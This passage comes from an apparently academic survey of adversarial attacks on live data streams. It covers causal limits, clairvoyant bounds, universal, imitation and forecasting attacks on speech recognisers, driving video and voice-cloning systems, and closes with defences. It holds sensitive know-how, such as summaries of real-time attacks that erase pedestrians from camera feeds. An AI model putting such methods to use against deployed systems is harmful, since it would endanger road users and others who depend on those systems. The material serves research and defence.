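Gong's formula sets the first d + 1 changes to zero, which is stricter than necessary. An attacker could play a sound prepared in advance immediately without breaking the causal rule, because that sound depends on none of the data. *VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to live speech, adding perturbations to stop other people from cloning the speaker's voice. Its network needs some speech as input before it can respond, so in the sentence "please protect my speech from voice synthesis" the first two words would be unprotected. *VSMask*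 covers them with a perturbation computed in advance.

### Knowing more, changing less

Gong and colleagues describe a trade-off between observation and action. At the start the attacker can still change nearly everything but knows nothing about the input. At the end they know all of it and can change none of it. Take a one-second command as 100 blocks of 0.01 seconds, with a delay of one block, which roughly matches Gong's experiment:

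| Blocks seen | Blocks still open to change, Gong's version | Blocks still open to change, Joe's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 100 |
| 25 | 74 | 76 |
| 50 | 49 | 51 |
| 75 | 24 | 26 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |

The number of blocks seen overstates what the attacker has learned, because many recordings begin with silence. Gong's attacker has five short bursts of noise to place and keeps revising its estimate of the best moment for each. In one recording shown in the paper, the estimates barely moved during the silence and settled only after half of the speech had passed. By then the attacker had already played three of the five bursts.

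### A two-step example

Let the model's score be

f = 4(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5)

with x₁ = 0.6. The attacker knows the formula, may change each input by up to 0.15, and wants f to be negative. The second input will be either 0.8 or 0.2.

| Attacker's choice | f if x₂ = 0.8 | f if x₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Lower x₁ to 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Lower x₁ to 0.45, then make the best change to x₂ | −0.09 | 0.03 |
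| Leave x₁ alone, then make the best change to x₂ | 0.06 | −0.18 |

If x₂ will be 0.8, the attacker has to lower x₁ below 0.5. If x₂ will be 0.2, the attacker has to keep x₁ above 0.5, which requires no change. No value of x₁ works in both cases, and the last two rows show that no later change to x₂ can correct the wrong choice.

Suppose that 0.8 arrives 70% of the time. These are the success rates:

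| Attacker | Success |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 30% |
| Must choose the change to x₂ before seeing it, and cannot change x₁ (Gong's version, no delay) | 30% |
| Waits for x₂, then changes only x₂ | 30% |
| Sees x₁ and changes it at once (Joe's version) | 70% |
| Knows x₂ in advance | 100% |

Lowering x₁ is the best any causal attacker can do, but it fails whenever x₂ turns out to be 0.2. An attacker who waits until the whole input is known does worse, achieving no more than if they had left it unchanged.

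The gap between 70% and 100% exists only for budgets above 0.1 and up to 0.3. The causal constraint matters in this range because the attacker has enough budget to win but not enough to undo a mistake. With a budget of 0.1 or less, x₁ cannot fall below 0.5, so foresight doesn't help and every attacker succeeds 30% of the time. With a budget above 0.3, the attacker can always push x₂ below 0.5 and leave x₁ unchanged, so even Gong's attacker wins every time.

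### What goes wrong, premise by premise

The slope of f with respect to x₁ is 4(x₂ − 0.5), which is 1.2 or −1.2 depending on x₂. The fast gradient sign method needs only the sign of this slope, but at the first step x₂ has not arrived, so the sign is not yet determined. The attacker can only guess it from the likely values of x₂. The average slope is positive, so they lower x₁ and get the 70%. Guessing may work less well on a deep network. Gong and colleagues warn that a model's confidence is unreliable when the model has only part of an input.

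On a linear score, the slope is the same whatever comes later, so a causal attacker, who sees only the input so far, loses nothing if the budget for each input is the same. Speech recognisers are far from linear. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) ran projected gradient descent, the repeated version of the gradient step, on the speech they had just heard and added the result to the speech that followed. The recogniser's word error rate rose from 11.3% to only 20.5%. When the same attack had the whole recording, the rate was 100.9%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. The researchers did not count the live attack's computing time, so slow hardware does not explain the difference.

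The second premise is that the attacker can revise any part of the perturbation until the end. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks depend on this because each step may change every component. On a stream, the attacker can still try many perturbations on a copy of the data so far, but has to commit to δ₁ before x₂ arrives. An attacker who lowered x₁ and then sees x₂ = 0.2 knows that lowering x₁ was a mistake but can no longer change δ₁.

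In a recurrent network, the mistake also stays in the hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the inputs so far. The network computes each new state from the old one and the current input. For the two-step score, the model could store h = x₁ − 0.5 at the first step and output 4h(x₂ − 0.5) at the second. Once the attacker has pushed h below zero, it is still below zero when x₂ arrives.

The hidden state can also help the attacker, because one early change can affect many later outputs. Joe and colleagues call this "victim model dynamics" and argue that a successful online attack has to exploit it. Their greedy attack does not, because it considers only the current output at each step. In the two-step example, the first step has no output, so a greedy attacker leaves x₁ unchanged and wins 30% of the time. Joe and colleagues describe the greedy attack as a lower bound on performance,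 which is true for the best causal attack but not for every causal attack. When they deliberately spoiled the forecasts in their predictive attack, it reached its target 25% of the time on a set of walking data, compared with 28% for the greedy attack.

The remaining assumption is that the input stays the same while the attacker computes. Chiquier and colleagues needed at least 3.13 seconds to attack two seconds of speech with projected gradient descent, so an attacker who processed one window after another would fall more than a second further behind each time. Joe and colleagues' predictive attack needed 0.25 seconds per step for driving video, where a new frame arrives about every 0.03 seconds. But the same attack took 0.03 seconds on hospital records with one entry per hour, and 0.05 seconds on energy data with one entry every ten minutes. Speed is therefore a problem only for fast streams,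 and better hardware may solve it, but the attacker would still not know x₂ in advance.

Attackers can also compute perturbations in advance. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (2023) describes an attack that uses a transparent display in front of a camera to show perturbations. Ordinary embedded hardware may be too slow to compute them in real time, so the attacker prepares one for each target class and uses a second sensor to choose which to show.

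### Holding the stream back

An attacker who controls the connection between the sensor and the model could delay the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) assumes an attacker of this kind, either a man in the middle who intercepts the video or malware that alters it before classification. In the two-step example, an attacker who holds x₁ until x₂ arrives has full access to the input and succeeds every time.

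This objection is correct wherever a delay is acceptable. A person who wants to protect a recorded voice clip can process the file for as long as they like before posting it, but in a live meeting everyone would hear the lag. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers 5 metres in a quarter of a second, so delaying its camera feed by that much could be dangerous in itself, and the car's software might detect the delay.

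Allowing a constant delay is also not enough if the attacker cannot keep pace with the input. Suppose each frame takes 0.25 seconds to attack and the camera records 30 frames per second. One computer falls steadily behind, but eight computers taking turns can keep up, with each frame a little over a quarter of a second late. This works only if the attacker can compute each frame's perturbation independently, but with a recurrent model, the right change to one frame depends on the changes to earlier frames.

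*Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on roadside cameras that works without seeing future frames. It pastes background from earlier frames over pedestrians and vehicles before the video reaches the detector. The attack takes 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, or about 6 to 14 frames per second, and uses no gradients of the target model. It replaces whole regions of the picture instead of making small changes, so it avoids the problem that the causal constraint creates for the three gradient attacks.

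Many attackers cannot delay the input to study it. For example, an attacker cannot pause a voice between the speaker's mouth and a microphone across the room. An intermediary on a computer network can delay packets, but *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* rules out buffering as impractical for its attacker. The classifiers in that study use packet timings as part of their input, so holding packets back to study them would itself perturb the input, probably by more than a small perturbation budget allows.

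### Attacking each frame as a complete input

If a model classifies each video frame without using earlier frames, each frame is a complete input, and an attacker who intercepts it can see and change all of it. Gong's objection then doesn't apply, and the fast gradient sign method works as published as long as the attacker can compute one gradient between frames.

Success on one frame may achieve little, though. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that keeps a car in its lane. The cars they considered limit steering changes to 0.25 degrees per control step. Even if an attacked frame produces a command to turn by 90 degrees, the steering angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame. At 45 miles per hour, this moves the car sideways by up to 0.3 millimetres, while leaving a highway lane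 takes 735 millimetres. The attacker therefore has to succeed on many frames in a row, and each success changes what the camera records next.

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) point out another difficulty, which is that an attacker cannot wait to collect the entire history when a model processes a moving window of recent data. They attack a model that predicts the next value of electricity use from a short window of past ones, and apply the fast gradient sign method and two iterative versions of it at selected time steps. Each window is complete when the model reads it, so the attacker can compute the gradient.

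An attacker can use the whole gradient if they can alter the stored window each time the model reads it. This means rewriting values the model has already used, because consecutive windows share every value except the oldest and the newest. An attacker who can only tamper with the meter as it reports can change just the newest value, which is one-sixtieth of the input in a window of 60 values. The altered value then stays in the window for the next 59 forecasts, so the window acts as a memory even though the model has no hidden state.

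*Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) studies a different problem, which arises with streams of complete items. The attacker can perturb each item as usual but may attack only a few, and has to choose them without knowing whether an easier one will come later. The causal constraint makes it harder to choose which items to attack, but does not affect how to perturb them.

### When the model waits for the whole recording

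Gong's voice-command recogniser waits for a full second of sound before classifying it, but an attacker who plays noise through the air can't wait that long. The noise can change each part of the recording only while that part is being recorded. The causal constraint depends on when the attacker can no longer change each part of the input, not on when the model classifies it. Malware on the device could wait for the full second, since it could alter the stored recording before the recogniser processes it.

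The attacker could also record the command, compute a perturbation offline and play the altered version later. Gong and colleagues explain why this is less useful. A nearby user will notice a command that nobody spoke, however natural it sounds. If no user is nearby, the attacker has no need to hide the perturbation. Secure systems also may not let the attacker start a new session.

### Why the clairvoyant attacker sets an upper bound

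Researchers judge a causal attack by comparing it with one by a hypothetical attacker who still acts step by step but knows all the inputs to come. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) calls this a clairvoyant online attack. That paper is about data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. Joe and colleagues make the same comparison for attacks on trained models.

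The clairvoyant attacker's best result is an upper bound on what any causal attack can achieve, provided the stream, goal and budget are the same for both. On a recorded stream, a causal attack produces some list of changes δ₁, …, δₙ within the budget. The clairvoyant attacker may choose any list within the budget, including that one, so their best list is at least as good. Since this holds for every recording, it also holds for the average over recordings.

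Operations researchers use this argument for decisions under uncertainty in general. El Shar and Jiang (2020), in *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning*, describe it as relaxing the "non-anticipativity" constraint, the rule that a decision cannot depend on events that have not happened yet. In symbols, with a for the attacker's actions and w for the unknown future,

max over a of E[reward(a, w)] ≤ E[max over a of reward(a, w)]

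where E is the average over possible futures. In the two-step example, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 1.

Partial foresight also gives a bound. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) restates a result by Brown, Smith and Sun that covers any extra information, so the best attack with one second of foresight bounds what any attacker with less foresight can achieve. This bound is at least as tight as the one from a fully clairvoyant attacker.

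El Shar and Jiang warn that bounds based on perfect information can be quite loose, and in the example the bound is 30 points too high. So a causal attack that scores well below the clairvoyant one may be poor, or it may already be the best possible.

One way to tighten the bound is to penalize the clairvoyant attacker for foresight, using score adjustments that average zero for an attacker who has none. In the two-step example, suppose success scores 1 point. An attacker who lowers x₁ loses 0.3 points if x₂ turns out to be 0.8 and gains 0.7 if it is 0.2. An attacker who leaves x₁ alone gains 0.3 points in the first case and loses 0.7 in the second. Without foresight, the adjustments average zero for either choice.

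| Choice | Score after payment if x₂ = 0.8 | Score after payment if x₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower x₁ | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Leave x₁ alone | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |

With these penalties, even an attacker who can see the future scores only 0.7, the same as the best causal attack. But setting the penalties perfectly requires knowing the success rate of each choice, which is what the researcher was trying to find out. El Shar and Jiang use estimates instead, which still give a valid bound but not an exact one.

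### When the system changes what it sees next

In driving, an attack changes later inputs, contrary to the argument's assumption. If an attack makes the lane appear further to the right, the car steers right, and the next frames show more of the road on that side. Sato and colleagues treat this effect as one of the main obstacles to attacking a lane-centring system.

A small example shows how the bound can fail. A camera measures how far a car is to the right of the lane's centre, and the controller moves the car left by the measured amount. A recording made without an attack contains two measurements, both 0. The attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.1 and wants the second one to be as far from 0 as possible. On the recording, even an attacker who knows every measurement in advance can move the second one only 0.1 away from 0.

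On the live system, the attacker adds 0.1 to the first measurement. The controller moves the car 0.1 to the left, so the true second measurement is −0.1, and the attacker subtracts another 0.1 to make it −0.2. This is double the supposed maximum, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the future to reach it. The supposed maximum can also be too high, since a perturbation computed for a recorded frame may fail on the different frame that the moving car produces.

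El Shar and Jiang model the next state as a function of the current state, the action and random noise. A valid bound would need a clairvoyant attacker in their sense, who knows the noise in advance and can calculate how the state responds to each action. A recording doesn't provide that response, because it contains only the states that followed from one series of actions. Sato and colleagues calculate it with a model of the car's motion, which they use to redraw later frames as they would appear from the car's new position.

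Open-loop driving tests replay recordings, while in closed-loop tests the car's actions change what it sees. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, calls open-loop tests insufficient and compares systems in closed loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines the two in a simulator that generates the car's view from its own actions while the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths. An exact clairvoyant attack in such a simulator would bound every causal attack there, but the bound would not hold on a real road, where other drivers react.

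Joe and colleagues' driving test is open-loop, meaning that in their equations the hidden state responds to the attack but the camera images do not. Each sequence lasts only 0.67 seconds, which limits the resulting error but does not remove it. In Sato and colleagues' tests on driving traces, the attacked car left its lane in about 0.9 seconds on average, so its view could change noticeably within 0.67 seconds.

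### When the clairvoyant attack is only approximate

The bound also requires the clairvoyant attacker to find the best perturbation, and no practical attack on a deep network guarantees that. Chiquier and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on complete recordings to learn what the best attack could be with access to the future. They then compared it with their own causal attack, in which a neural network hears the last two seconds of speech and predicts a perturbation for the next half second. Both had the same loudness limit. The table gives the recogniser's word error rate:

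| Recogniser | No attack | Causal attack | Offline attack on the whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.3% | 80.2% | 100.9% |
| With a noise-removal step first | 12.1% | 47.0% | 28.0% |

In the second row, the offline attack did much worse than the causal attack, even though it had access to future input. The best possible attack with that access could not do worse, because it could use the causal attack's perturbation and cause the same 47.0%, so the offline attack must have missed better perturbations. It ran for only 30 steps on each recording, while Chiquier and colleagues had trained their network in advance against the noise remover. The noise remover may also have given the offline attack poor gradients, as some defences against image attacks do.

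The same caution applies to *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), which uses a clairvoyant attack as an upper bound for data poisoning and computes it with a general-purpose solver that may stop at a local optimum. Joe and colleagues also compute their clairvoyant attack with repeated gradient steps. They report that their predictive attack reaches 98% of the clairvoyant attack's success, but they are comparing it with the best attack they found, and the figure could be lower relative to the true optimum.

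## Attacks that do without the unseen part of the input

An attacker can target a live stream without seeing the complete input in three ways: prepare one perturbation that works on most inputs, train a network to imitate an offline attack, or forecast the unseen part of the input. All three use examples of similar inputs to compensate for the missing information.

### One perturbation for most inputs

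An attacker can compute a universal perturbation before the stream starts, so it satisfies the causal constraint automatically.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns from DeepFool steps. They set a limit on the size of the pattern v and a target for the share of images whose label it should change, then proceeded as follows:

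1. Start with v = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Take the next image x and check whether adding v already changes its label. If it does, move on.
3. If it does not, run DeepFool from x + v until the label changes, and add the resulting step to v.
4. If v is now larger than the limit, project it back to the limit.
5. Go through the images again until v changes the labels of enough of them.

On the small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂, suppose the sample contains (0.6, 0.2), with a score of 1, and (0.8, 0.1), with a score of 2. The first input gives v = (−0.12, 0.16). Adding this to the second input lowers its score from 2 to 1, so DeepFool adds the same step again and v becomes (−0.24, 0.32). With the small overshoot, this v changes the classification of both inputs.

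A third input, (0.2, 0.4), is negative, with a score of −1. The pattern lowers its score to −3, further from the boundary, so DeepFool adds (0.36, −0.48) to the pattern to bring the input back to the boundary. The pattern is now (0.12, −0.16), and the two positive inputs have their old labels again. No pattern v can work on all three inputs, because on a linear model v shifts every score by the same amount.

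The attacker's task is easier when there are many classes, because a pattern that pushes every image towards one label changes the labels of all the images that didn't already have it. Something similar happened on GoogLeNet, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the perturbed images mostly ended up in a few "dominant" classes, even though the algorithm wasn't set to target them.

They computed each pattern from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on 50,000 others. The L∞ limit was 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. The L2 limit was 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. The table gives the share of test images whose predicted label changed.

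| Network | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates count any change of label, including a change from a wrong label to the right one. The attacker also needs few samples. On GoogLeNet, 500 images were enough to make a pattern that fooled the network on more than 30% of new images, even though a sample of that size leaves out at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

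The patterns also transferred between networks, with success rates from 39% to 74%. An attacker may therefore succeed without seeing the input or having white-box access to the model, though less often.

A universal pattern has to be larger than a perturbation made for a particular image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an L2 length of about 20,000 to change a typical image's label. That is √n times the length of the smallest perturbation that changes it, where n is the number of input values. With n at about 150,000, the smallest perturbation has a length of roughly 50. A universal pattern of length 2,000 is therefore about 40 times as long as a perturbation made for the image, but a tenth as long as the random noise.

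They attribute this to decision boundaries facing in similar directions near different images. They collected the directions of the smallest perturbations for many images on CaffeNet and found that a small number of directions accounted for most of them. A random perturbation made from the 100 most important directions fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random perturbation of the same length and 85% for the universal pattern.

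### When the attacker does not know where a clip begins

An attack pattern that changes over time has to line up with the frames the model receives, a problem that doesn't arise with a single image. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* studies this problem with C3D, a network that recognises actions from 16-frame clips. The attacker knows the length of a clip but not which frame it starts at.

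The perturbation that an ordinary attack computes for a frame depends heavily on where the clip starts. The researchers used the basic iterative method to attack overlapping clips and compared the perturbations for the same frame. When the frame was fifth in one clip and ninth in another, the average correlation between its two perturbations was only 0.39.

Their solution is a pattern that works in any rotation. Suppose clips have four frames and the attacker repeats the perturbations p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ in a loop. A clip that starts at the third frame receives p₃, p₄, p₁, p₂, and a clip that starts at any other frame also receives a rotation of the same sequence. The researchers therefore trained a generator network to produce 16 perturbation frames that fool C3D under all 16 rotations.

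They also wanted to hide one action without affecting the classification of the others, since a camera that misclassifies everything would attract attention. An ordinary universal perturbation made C3D misclassify 84.0% of the clips of someone applying lipstick, but left it correct on only 45.2% of the clips of other actions. When they also trained the generator to preserve the other labels, C3D misclassified 84.5% of the lipstick clips and was correct on 88.0% of the others.

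Those results are for perfect alignment. Over all 16 possible offsets, the average success rate on the lipstick clips fell to 68.3% without the circular design and stayed at 84% with it. On clips of a hand gesture in which the hand slides to the right, the rates were 52.4% without the design and 85.1% with it. Without an attack, C3D misclassified about 4% of the clips in the first dataset and 10% in the second.

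The simplest way to remove the timing problem is to add the same image to every frame. This worked about as well on the lipstick clips. On clips of people shaking their hands, it reduced the success rate from 79.0% to 70.9%, which the researchers attribute to movement mattering more in recognising that gesture.

*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) also adds the same image to every frame, but it targets networks that locate objects. The method averages the loss over the frames of a clip and penalises complicated patterns. To attack live video, an attacker would have to compute the pattern from earlier footage and hope that it works on the new frames.

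*GhostPrefix* (2026) puts the universal perturbation in a short sound before the speech, where it does not have to line up with anything the speaker says. The attack depends on the recogniser carrying the sound's effect forward into later output, the same property of recurrent models that makes early mistakes hard for an attacker to undo. It targets general transcription, whereas earlier work on live audio mostly dealt with narrower tasks, such as recognising one of ten commands.

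### Imitating an offline attack

A universal perturbation does not depend on what the attacker hears once the stream has started, but the attack by Gong and colleagues does. Their attacker listens to a spoken command, such as "stop" or "left", and plays five bursts of noise while the person is still speaking. Each burst lasts 0.01 seconds, so together they cover 5% of a one-second recording. The loudness is fixed in advance, and the attacker chooses only when to play each burst.

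Gong and colleagues gave the network examples to learn from, taken from an offline attack they call the expert. They had first considered ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the network would try different timings and learn from the results. However, the attacker finds out whether the attack succeeded only at the end of the recording, so the network would have little to learn from along the way.

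Gong and colleagues used differential evolution as the expert, rather than one of the three gradient attacks, because the attacker in their study has no access to the recogniser's parameters or gradients. The attacker can query the recogniser without limit and see its predictions and confidences. Differential evolution keeps a group of candidate solutions, combines them into new ones and retains those that do better. In this study, each candidate was a set of five times, and a candidate did better if it lowered the recogniser's confidence in its original answer. With 10 candidates and 75 rounds, the search needed roughly 750 queries per recording, and the researchers ran it on more than 20,000 recordings.

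They then trained a recurrent network to predict the expert's five times from the part of the recording heard so far. The network updates its predictions every 0.01 seconds. The attacker plays the burst as soon as a predicted time arrives or has already passed.

At the highest noise level, the network changed the recogniser's answer in up to 43.5% of trials, compared with 90.5% for the best offline expert. At most other noise levels, its success rate was 30 to 50% of the expert's. On recordings that neither the recogniser nor the attack network had trained on, its best result was 42.2%, so it was not simply memorising the examples.

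The gap between 43.5% and 90.5% seems to come more from the network's imperfect imitation of the expert than from not knowing the future. On average, the bursts came 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's times, and the network's predictions were still off by 0.1091 seconds when it had heard the whole recording. Hearing the rest of the command would therefore have barely reduced the timing error.

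One cause is that the expert, differential evolution, involves random choices, so two runs on the same recording can give different answers. Suppose one run puts a burst at 0.2 seconds and another puts it at 0.6, and both work. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the average, 0.4 seconds, which may work for neither. Gong and colleagues recommend a deterministic expert where possible. An attacker with white-box access could use a gradient attack as the expert, but gradient attacks are harder to adapt to unusual constraints such as five bursts of fixed length.

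The network also can't adjust its plan after a mistake. It always predicts the times the expert would have chosen if free to pick any, even after it has played a burst at the wrong moment. Gong and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

The test was easier than a real attack because the researchers added the noise to the recordings digitally and did not model how a loudspeaker and a room would weaken and distort it. Gong and colleagues say the bursts are audible even at low volume but sound like ordinary buzzing or interference.

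### Forecasting the input

Joe and colleagues keep the optimisation that Gong and colleagues replaced with a network. At each step, their predictive attack forecasts the next few inputs and runs projected gradient descent on the forecast as if it were the real input. The attacker knows the model's parameters and has example streams to train the forecaster on.

Let Lᵢ be the attacker's loss at step i, which is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants. The attacker chooses the current change δₜ to minimise

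Lₜ + E[Lₜ₊₁ + Lₜ₊₂ + … + Lₜ₊ₖ]

where E is the average over possible futures given the inputs so far, and K is the lookahead, the number of future steps the attacker considers. Each loss depends on the hidden state, which in turn depends on the earlier changes. The attacker therefore optimises δₜ together with planned changes to the next K inputs, but applies only δₜ. When the next real input arrives, the attacker makes a new forecast and plans again.

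In the earlier two-step example, looking one step ahead is enough to show that lowering x₁ lowers the average score. The predictive attack therefore reaches the best causal success rate, 70%. The greedy attack, which uses only the current output, reaches 30%.

Joe and colleagues tested six kinds of data: columns of handwritten digits, columns of clothing images, hourly hospital records, accelerometer readings from people walking, driving video and a building's energy use. The attacker wanted the model's outputs to follow a changing target. For the first four, which were classification tasks, they measured success as the share of steps at which the model output the target label. For the last two, where the model predicted steering angles and energy use, they measured the squared distance between the output and the target value.

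On average, the predictive attack reached 98% of the clairvoyant attack's targeted success and 138% of the greedy attack's. Joe and colleagues also tried a version that uses randomly chosen past inputs in place of forecasts, which they call the IID attack. It reached 93% of the predictive attack's performance. If these averages can be combined, the attacks compare roughly as follows:

| Attack | What stands in for the future | Success relative to the clairvoyant attack |
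|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 71% |
| Random-future | Randomly chosen past inputs | 91% |
| Predictive | Forecasts | 98% |

Random inputs provide about three-quarters of the improvement over the greedy attack, even though they contain no information about how this particular stream will continue. They let the attacker estimate how a change made now will affect later outputs through the hidden state.

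Whether that is enough depends on the model. If the score is linear, any stand-in for the future would give the attacker the right direction. In the two-step example, the right direction depends on x₂. If the two possible values of x₂ were equally common in past data, random samples would give no direction, but a good forecaster could still identify the more likely value.

Joe and colleagues also tested how much the forecasts matter by mixing 40% random noise into them. The table shows the success of targeted attacks on the four classification tasks.

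| Data | Normal forecasts | Noisy forecasts | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 66% | 64% | 56% |
| Clothing | 76% | 74% | 63% |
| Hospital records | 85% | 80% | 52% |
| Walking | 34% | 25% | 28% |

On the hospital records, even the attack with noisy forecasts did far better than the greedy one. Joe and colleagues suspect that this model relies heavily on its memory, since a patient's condition can depend on what happened hours ago. A bad forecast was worse than none only on the walking data.

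Looking further ahead, with a larger K, increased the attacker's success only while the forecasts were accurate. Success then fell as the attacker began to plan around inputs that never arrived.

The 98% figure is probably favourable, because Joe and colleagues calculated it at the largest budget they tried for each dataset. A large budget can reduce the value of knowing the future, as it did in the two-step example, so the gap to the clairvoyant attack may be wider at intermediate budgets.

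They also compared their predictive attack with their own re-implementation of Gong's imitation attack, counting only the last output. The predictive attack achieved 88 to 100% of the offline expert's success and the imitation attack 24 to 94%. But the predictive attack has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which made it too slow for live driving video, while the imitation attack needs only one pass through a trained network.

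An attacker who has enough computing power gets a lot of control over the errors. By changing how the losses are weighted, Joe and colleagues could confine most of the errors to the last quarter of a stream. With a different objective, they roughly doubled the largest sudden steering error relative to the average one. When the attacker knew the model's architecture but not its parameters and had to train a substitute, success on the classification tasks fell to 63% of the white-box level on average.

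### Forecasting the noise instead of the speech

Speech is too fast and too varied for this kind of planning. Chiquier and colleagues considered it infeasible to generate the upcoming speech and then attack it, so their network predicts the noise directly. Their method, Neural Voice Camouflage, is meant to let people talk in a room without automatic eavesdropping, so the "attacker" is the person who wants privacy.

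They trained the network g to maximise the average of

J(speech + g(earlier speech), transcript)

where J is the recogniser's loss and the noise stays within a loudness limit. Unlike in Gong's method, there is no expert to copy. The recogniser's own gradients show the network which noise would have worked, over 100 hours of recorded speech. Since the same two seconds can lead to many different sentences, the network learns noise that does reasonably well against all of them.

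Training the network is slow, but it is finished before anyone speaks. In use, the network takes only 0.014 seconds to compute each half-second of noise. It needs two seconds of speech as input, and the noise starts playing half a second after that input ends, so the first 2.5 seconds of a conversation are unprotected.

The network's noise produced a word error rate of 80.2% in DeepSpeech, the standard recogniser in these tests. White noise produced a rate of 12.8% at the same loudness limit and 47.1% at a limit 12.5 times as high. People who transcribed the recordings made only 4% more errors when the network's noise was present.

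Chiquier and colleagues tested whether the network was responding to its input by swapping the noise between recordings. The error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. Noise made for another recording still caused some errors, as a universal perturbation would, but most of the effect came from matching the noise to the speaker's recent words.

Long words were easier to disrupt than short ones, perhaps because the network had more structure to predict. "Remembered" became almost unrecognisable to the system, while "held" and "often" were unaffected. Very common words such as "the" and "our", which matter least to an eavesdropper, were the hardest to hide.

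On Wav2Vec2, a recogniser that the network had not trained against, the error rate rose from 3.8% to 28.0%. That is a much weaker result, but the test is closer to the situation of someone who does not know what software might be transcribing their speech.

VSMask protects against voice cloning. Cloning software turns a sample of someone's speech into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then generates new speech from those numbers. Wang and colleagues trained a network to produce noise that moves the numbers towards those for another person's voice. The network takes 1.25 seconds of speech as input and, after a 0.4-second delay, adds 0.4 seconds of noise. A perturbation prepared in advance covers the first 1.65 seconds.

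They made 100 clones of each of 60 speakers and checked how many passed a speaker verification system as the real person. The ranges cover different combinations of male and female voices.

| Protection | Loudness limit | Clones that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.0–93.2% |
| Random noise | 0.15 | 81.5–89.0% |
| Repeated universal perturbation | 0.12 | 8.6–12.5% |
| VSMask | 0.10 | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent on the whole recording | 0.10 | 0% |

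In this direct comparison, the forecast did better than the fixed pattern while using quieter noise, though the fixed pattern still stopped about nine in ten clones. The offline attack had slightly lower voice similarity scores than VSMask, but it took about 20 times as long as the recording.

The zero pass rate depends on knowing which cloning software the other side will use. When Wang and colleagues made the noise for one program and cloned the voice with another, up to 15.2% of the clones passed. The noise also lowered the verification system's accuracy on the real person's speech from 98.8% to 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a phone could cancel its own noise before checking who is speaking.

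Live playback worked in both studies, but only in small tests. Chiquier and colleagues show a few examples from two rooms. Wang and colleagues played the noise from a laptop half a metre from the speaker in a quiet room, using a filter that would need redesigning for each new room.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, also forecast the speech, but predict its words instead of its sound. In their Semantic Gambit attack, a large language model predicts the coming words while the person is still talking, and the attack uses them as context. It raised the word error rate to 35.6%, about three times the rate for the best earlier streaming attack in their tests.

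The 35.6% error rate can't be compared directly with the much higher 80.2% from 2021, because the error rate depends heavily on the recogniser, the loudness limit and the delay. Since 35.6% is a threefold improvement, the earlier attack reached only about 12% under the same conditions. That improvement is better evidence than the absolute figure. It suggests that knowing the likely next words helps even an attacker who can't predict exactly how they will sound.

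Other recent work aims to make attacks faster. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) replaces repeated gradient steps with a fast generator that works on a compressed form of the audio. Its targeted attacks on audio classifiers have success rates from 77% to 99%. Even with an instant generator, an attacker would need the complete sound or a way to predict the rest of it.

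### Unknown controls and camera paths

World models generate video of what would happen if a user or machine took certain actions. In *BadWorld* (2026), the attacker can see and change the starting image but doesn't know the controls that will follow, such as the direction in which a user will steer. There is also no correct future video to compare with the model's output, so the attacker tries to make the output differ as much as possible from what the model would have generated without the attack.

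The researchers handle the unknown controls by searching for control sequences on which the current perturbation does poorly, then improving the perturbation against those. This can give a different result from averaging over the controls. Suppose the user is equally likely to turn left or right. One perturbation changes the video by 10 units if they turn left and by 0 if they turn right, while another changes it by 4 units either way. The first has the better average, 5 against 4, but it has no effect when the user turns right, so a search for the hardest controls favours the second.

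*Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) attacks world models and video-understanding models with a printed texture. The attacker doesn't know what path the camera will take, so they optimise one texture over many videos and paths. For every frame, they work out how the texture would appear from the camera's position and which parts something else would hide. Earlier researchers used this kind of averaging for single photographs, and this attack extends it to sequences of views. It may share a weakness with that earlier work, since Yuan and Zhang found that warping a flat picture of a patch can badly mispredict how a real patch performs.

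### Defences

The weakness of a fixed pattern is that a defender may be able to learn it. Wang and colleagues point out that someone who records a repeating perturbation during a pause in the speech can use the recording to remove it. Chiquier and colleagues make a similar argument in favor of noise that adapts to the speaker. A recording of that noise doesn't help a defender, because the pattern will be different a second later.

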